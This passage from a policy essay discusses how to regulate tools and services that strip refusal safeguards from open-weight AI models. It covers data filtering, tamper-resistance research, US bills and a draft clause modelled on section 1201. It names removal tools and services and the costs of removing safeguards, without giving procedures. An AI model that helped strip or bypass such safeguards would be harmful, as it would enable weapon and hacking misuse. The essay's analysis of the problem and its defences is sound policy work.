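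The bill's threshold was 10^26 computing operations, about sixteen times the estimated total used to train Llama 3.3, so it would have missed many models that people now alter on home computers. The bill also required a kind of protection that nobody knew how to guarantee, and researchers have only partly solved that problem since.

The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They next tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

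Filtering training data makes refusals less important, because removing a refusal cannot reveal something the model never learned. People adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion much less after its developer filtered out sexual images, which is consistent with this. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information supplied in the question or through a search tool. Their models were small, and a larger one might work out more from the data that remained.

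The method will probably suit biology better than computer security. A general-purpose model can do without detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But a model needs to understand software flaws to write good software, so filtering out that knowledge would leave the developer with a worse product.

Other researchers try to make refusals harder to remove, as in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. These defences are difficult to evaluate. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) retested published defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A developer could therefore honestly report that a safeguard had survived every test, even though a hobbyist could remove it within a week of release.

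Tamper resistance is less effective when people can share modified models. If a better defence raised the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards a hundredfold, from $4,400 to $440,000, most hobbyists and criminals would give up, but one well-funded person could still remove them and post the result for everyone else to download free. Tamper resistance would therefore work best alongside rules on hosts, which would make the shared copy harder to find.

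A more achievable duty would be for developers to test a model with its refusals removed. This costs little compared with training a leading model, and the results would show a regulator what the public could do with the weights. If the altered model gave substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, the developer could filter the training data, delay publication or keep the weights private.

Özcan and colleagues propose selective openness, in which developers share more capable models under suitable conditions and withhold them when misuse is a credible threat. They accept that some models are safe to publish even if anyone can alter them. The hardest question is who decides whether a threat is credible, since the developer has a commercial interest and a government agency might prefer to refuse.

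A duty on developers would also be hard to enforce abroad, however well it was drafted. American law can bind Meta and OpenAI, but it has much less power over Z.ai or DeepSeek. If the duty made American companies publish less, more people would start from Chinese models. The United States could restrict domestic businesses' use of those models, but probably not the models' circulation.

### Punishing misuse and protecting research

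The main advantage of heavier penalties for harmful use is that they would impose little on lawful users. A legislature could, for example, lengthen the sentence for fraud or hacking if the offender used an altered model. But the original GLM-5.3 also often helped with simulated attacks, and it is hard to see why a criminal who removed a model's refusals deserves a longer sentence than one who got past them with persuasive prompts.

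The deterrent effect would probably be small too. Serious attacks already carry long sentences, and the police have little chance of catching anyone beforehand when the model runs on a private computer. Longer sentences make more sense for suppliers who know a particular customer is committing crimes, because suppliers usually want to stay in business.

A notification rule would be even less demanding. Under a rule like the one for encryption code, a programmer who published a removal tool would only have to email its web address to a government office. The office would learn little that it could not find by searching GitHub, but it would have someone to contact when a tool worked on an unusually dangerous model. Toolmakers who distrust the government might refuse to notify it, so the list would be missing the people officials most needed to reach.

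A research safe harbour would give people a reason to take part by legally protecting those who meet certain conditions. A researcher who alters Llama to test its safeguards may be breaching Meta's licence. The safe harbour could prevent Meta from suing if the researcher acted in good faith, told the company about serious weaknesses and did not sell the altered model. Portugal's exemption for security researchers has similar conditions.

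Unlike section 1201's research exception, the safe harbour should depend on how researchers handle their results, not on their training or employment. It would cover sending altered weights to a few colleagues, but might not cover posting the weights of a highly capable model for anyone to download.

### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. They released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. A separate bill in the Senate, S. 5057, has the same name. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which first appeared in July.

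All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, set out how they differ:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block a release | Set by the government |
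| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Part of a licensing system |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal standards |

That comparison doesn't mention open weights, altered models or the removal of safeguards, and neither does the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Each proposal's effect on removal tools would depend largely on how it defines a developer and a release.

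An order to block an open-weight model is useful only before publication, so a regulator would need to see the model early. The regulator would also need to test it with its refusals removed, since an evaluation of the original version could badly underestimate the danger.

A rule that binds developers must also settle who counts as the developer of an altered copy. Under a draft statute by Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights becomes the developer of the new version. If the MONITOR Act used that definition for its licences without a size limit, a hobbyist might need federal approval to upload an altered copy of Llama. Without such a definition, an altered copy of an approved model might need no approval.

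A size threshold would avoid burdening hobbyists, but it would also exempt those who remove safeguards. The original FRONTIER Act based duties on developer size, and one of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said it would focus on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that regulation should depend on a company's characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing, because the largest risks come from how a few organisations work. That is sensible for frontier laboratories, but the people who remove refusals spend very little.

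The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Suppose somebody removed a model's refusals and the model then attacked a hospital's computers. The hospital might argue that the original developer should have expected this, while the developer would blame whoever altered the model. Few American companies would risk publishing weights if courts sided with the hospital, but developers would have little financial reason to make their safeguards harder to remove if courts always sided with them. A reasonable compromise would be to hold the developer liable only if it had skipped tests or precautions the regulator required.

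The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the Act passed. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so developers could publish an open model as capable as today's best closed ones long before those measures took effect.

Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version aimed to set uniform national standards. States could therefore add their own rules on removal tools, and hosts might face rules that differ between states, as New Jersey's and Colorado's gun-file laws do now. Congress has not passed any of the three proposals, and only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

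### The dispute over open weights

Legislators are also under pressure to encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a separate bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Removal tools work on both, so if the bill succeeded, there would be more American models for people to alter.

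The letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and many other organisations signed makes the broadest case for openness. According to Slater, it argues that open models widen access, increase competition, give users more control and can improve security. It acknowledges some real risks and calls for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Its signatories could support rules on a company that sells altered models to anonymous customers, or on suppliers who knowingly help criminals, without contradicting the letter.

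Nvidia also has money at stake, because open models run on its chips. Its purchase of Hugging Face gives it a second interest, since the host's traffic depends partly on how freely people can publish. But the purchase could improve moderation, because Nvidia can easily afford reviewers and has a larger reputation to protect.

The leading American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without facing lawsuits for collusion. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute, proposes granting this only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

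The proposal appeals mainly because developers could plan around American releases instead of relying on Qwen or DeepSeek. The institute thinks Chinese models succeed largely on price, because many companies can host the same weights and compete for customers. It also objects to Beijing's influence over what the models say. But the proposal would deliberately increase the supply of capable weights, so its risk evaluations would have to assume that somebody would remove the refusals. A model that passed only with its safeguards in place would not be safe to publish on any schedule.

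Anthropic puts more weight on developer control, and the vulnerabilities found in its restricted programme support that position for cyberattacks. It had earlier proposed fairly light rules that would require large developers to publish a framework for handling serious risks, confirm before releasing a frontier model that they had followed it, and describe each new model in a public document. These rules would inform the public about a model's risks but would not by themselves make its refusals harder to remove.

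The company has since circulated a stronger draft law, which leaked in October 2026. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

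Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that it puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of its stated concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to revise it. For open-weight models, the 50-casualty threshold would be useful only if officials applied it to the model with its refusals removed.

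### A clause modelled on section 1201

A law could combine several of these options. The following clause borrows section 1201's tests of design and marketing, but it limits them to two dangers and adds exceptions for research, vetted services and hosts:

> (1) A person must not offer to the public, or provide for payment, a program, model or service that
>
> (a) is primarily designed to remove a covered safeguard from an AI model, or to provide a model without one; or
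>
> (b) the person markets for use without a covered safeguard.
>
> (2) A "covered safeguard" is training that makes a model refuse substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or with unauthorised access to a computer.
>
> (3) This section does not apply to
>
> (a) research findings, or source code published to explain or test them;
>
> (b) a service that has verified a customer's identity and lawful purpose; or
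>
> (c) a host that removes an item promptly after a notice identifies it.

The clause omits section 1201's ban on tools with "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention. A free research program may have no commercial use at all, so that ban would most affect people who make no money from their tools.

An academic could publish a paper on how refusals work and source code that lets others check the results. She could also send altered weights to a colleague for free, because that would be neither a public offer nor a sale. If she posted the same weights on a public website, she would probably break the law, since the research exception covers only findings and source code. Some scientists would find that too strict, and the exception could be widened to cover weights for small models whose altered versions had passed a danger test.

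A hobbyist who altered a model at home would commit no offence, but uploading it would be riskier. He might say that he had meant to remove the refusals to write violent fiction, and that doing so had also removed the safeguards against weapons and hacking. Judge Kaplan gave little weight to the DeCSS programmers' motives, but a court would still have to decide whether a tool that removes every refusal is "primarily designed" to remove those two safeguards. If the court decided that it was not, the rule would not cover most removal programs. Legislators could replace "primarily designed" with "capable of", but the clause would then cover ordinary software for adapting models.

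Weidmann could make the same argument about Heretic and also claim the exception for source code. A court might accept that exception for the readable code on GitHub, but not for a version that somebody else packaged for users who never look at the code. The clause would therefore do more to make the tool less convenient to use than to stop people from learning how it works, and a ban on programs can't realistically do much beyond that.

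A host such as Hugging Face would not be liable until it received a notice about a particular model, and would then have to remove that model promptly. Rival developers or activists might send notices about lawful models, so the full statute would need an appeal process and a penalty for false claims. Notices would also have to cover compressed copies, because a notice that identified only one file would leave the others online.

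The clause would affect paid services most. Abliteration.ai provides models without these safeguards and advertises them as unrestricted, so it would meet both tests. It could stay in business by verifying its customers, and its stated aim of helping defenders suggests many of them should pass. The company would lose anonymous customers, including some with good reasons for privacy. A small security consultant without a well-known employer could also have trouble proving a lawful purpose, so the law would need to specify what evidence is enough, such as a client's written permission for a test.
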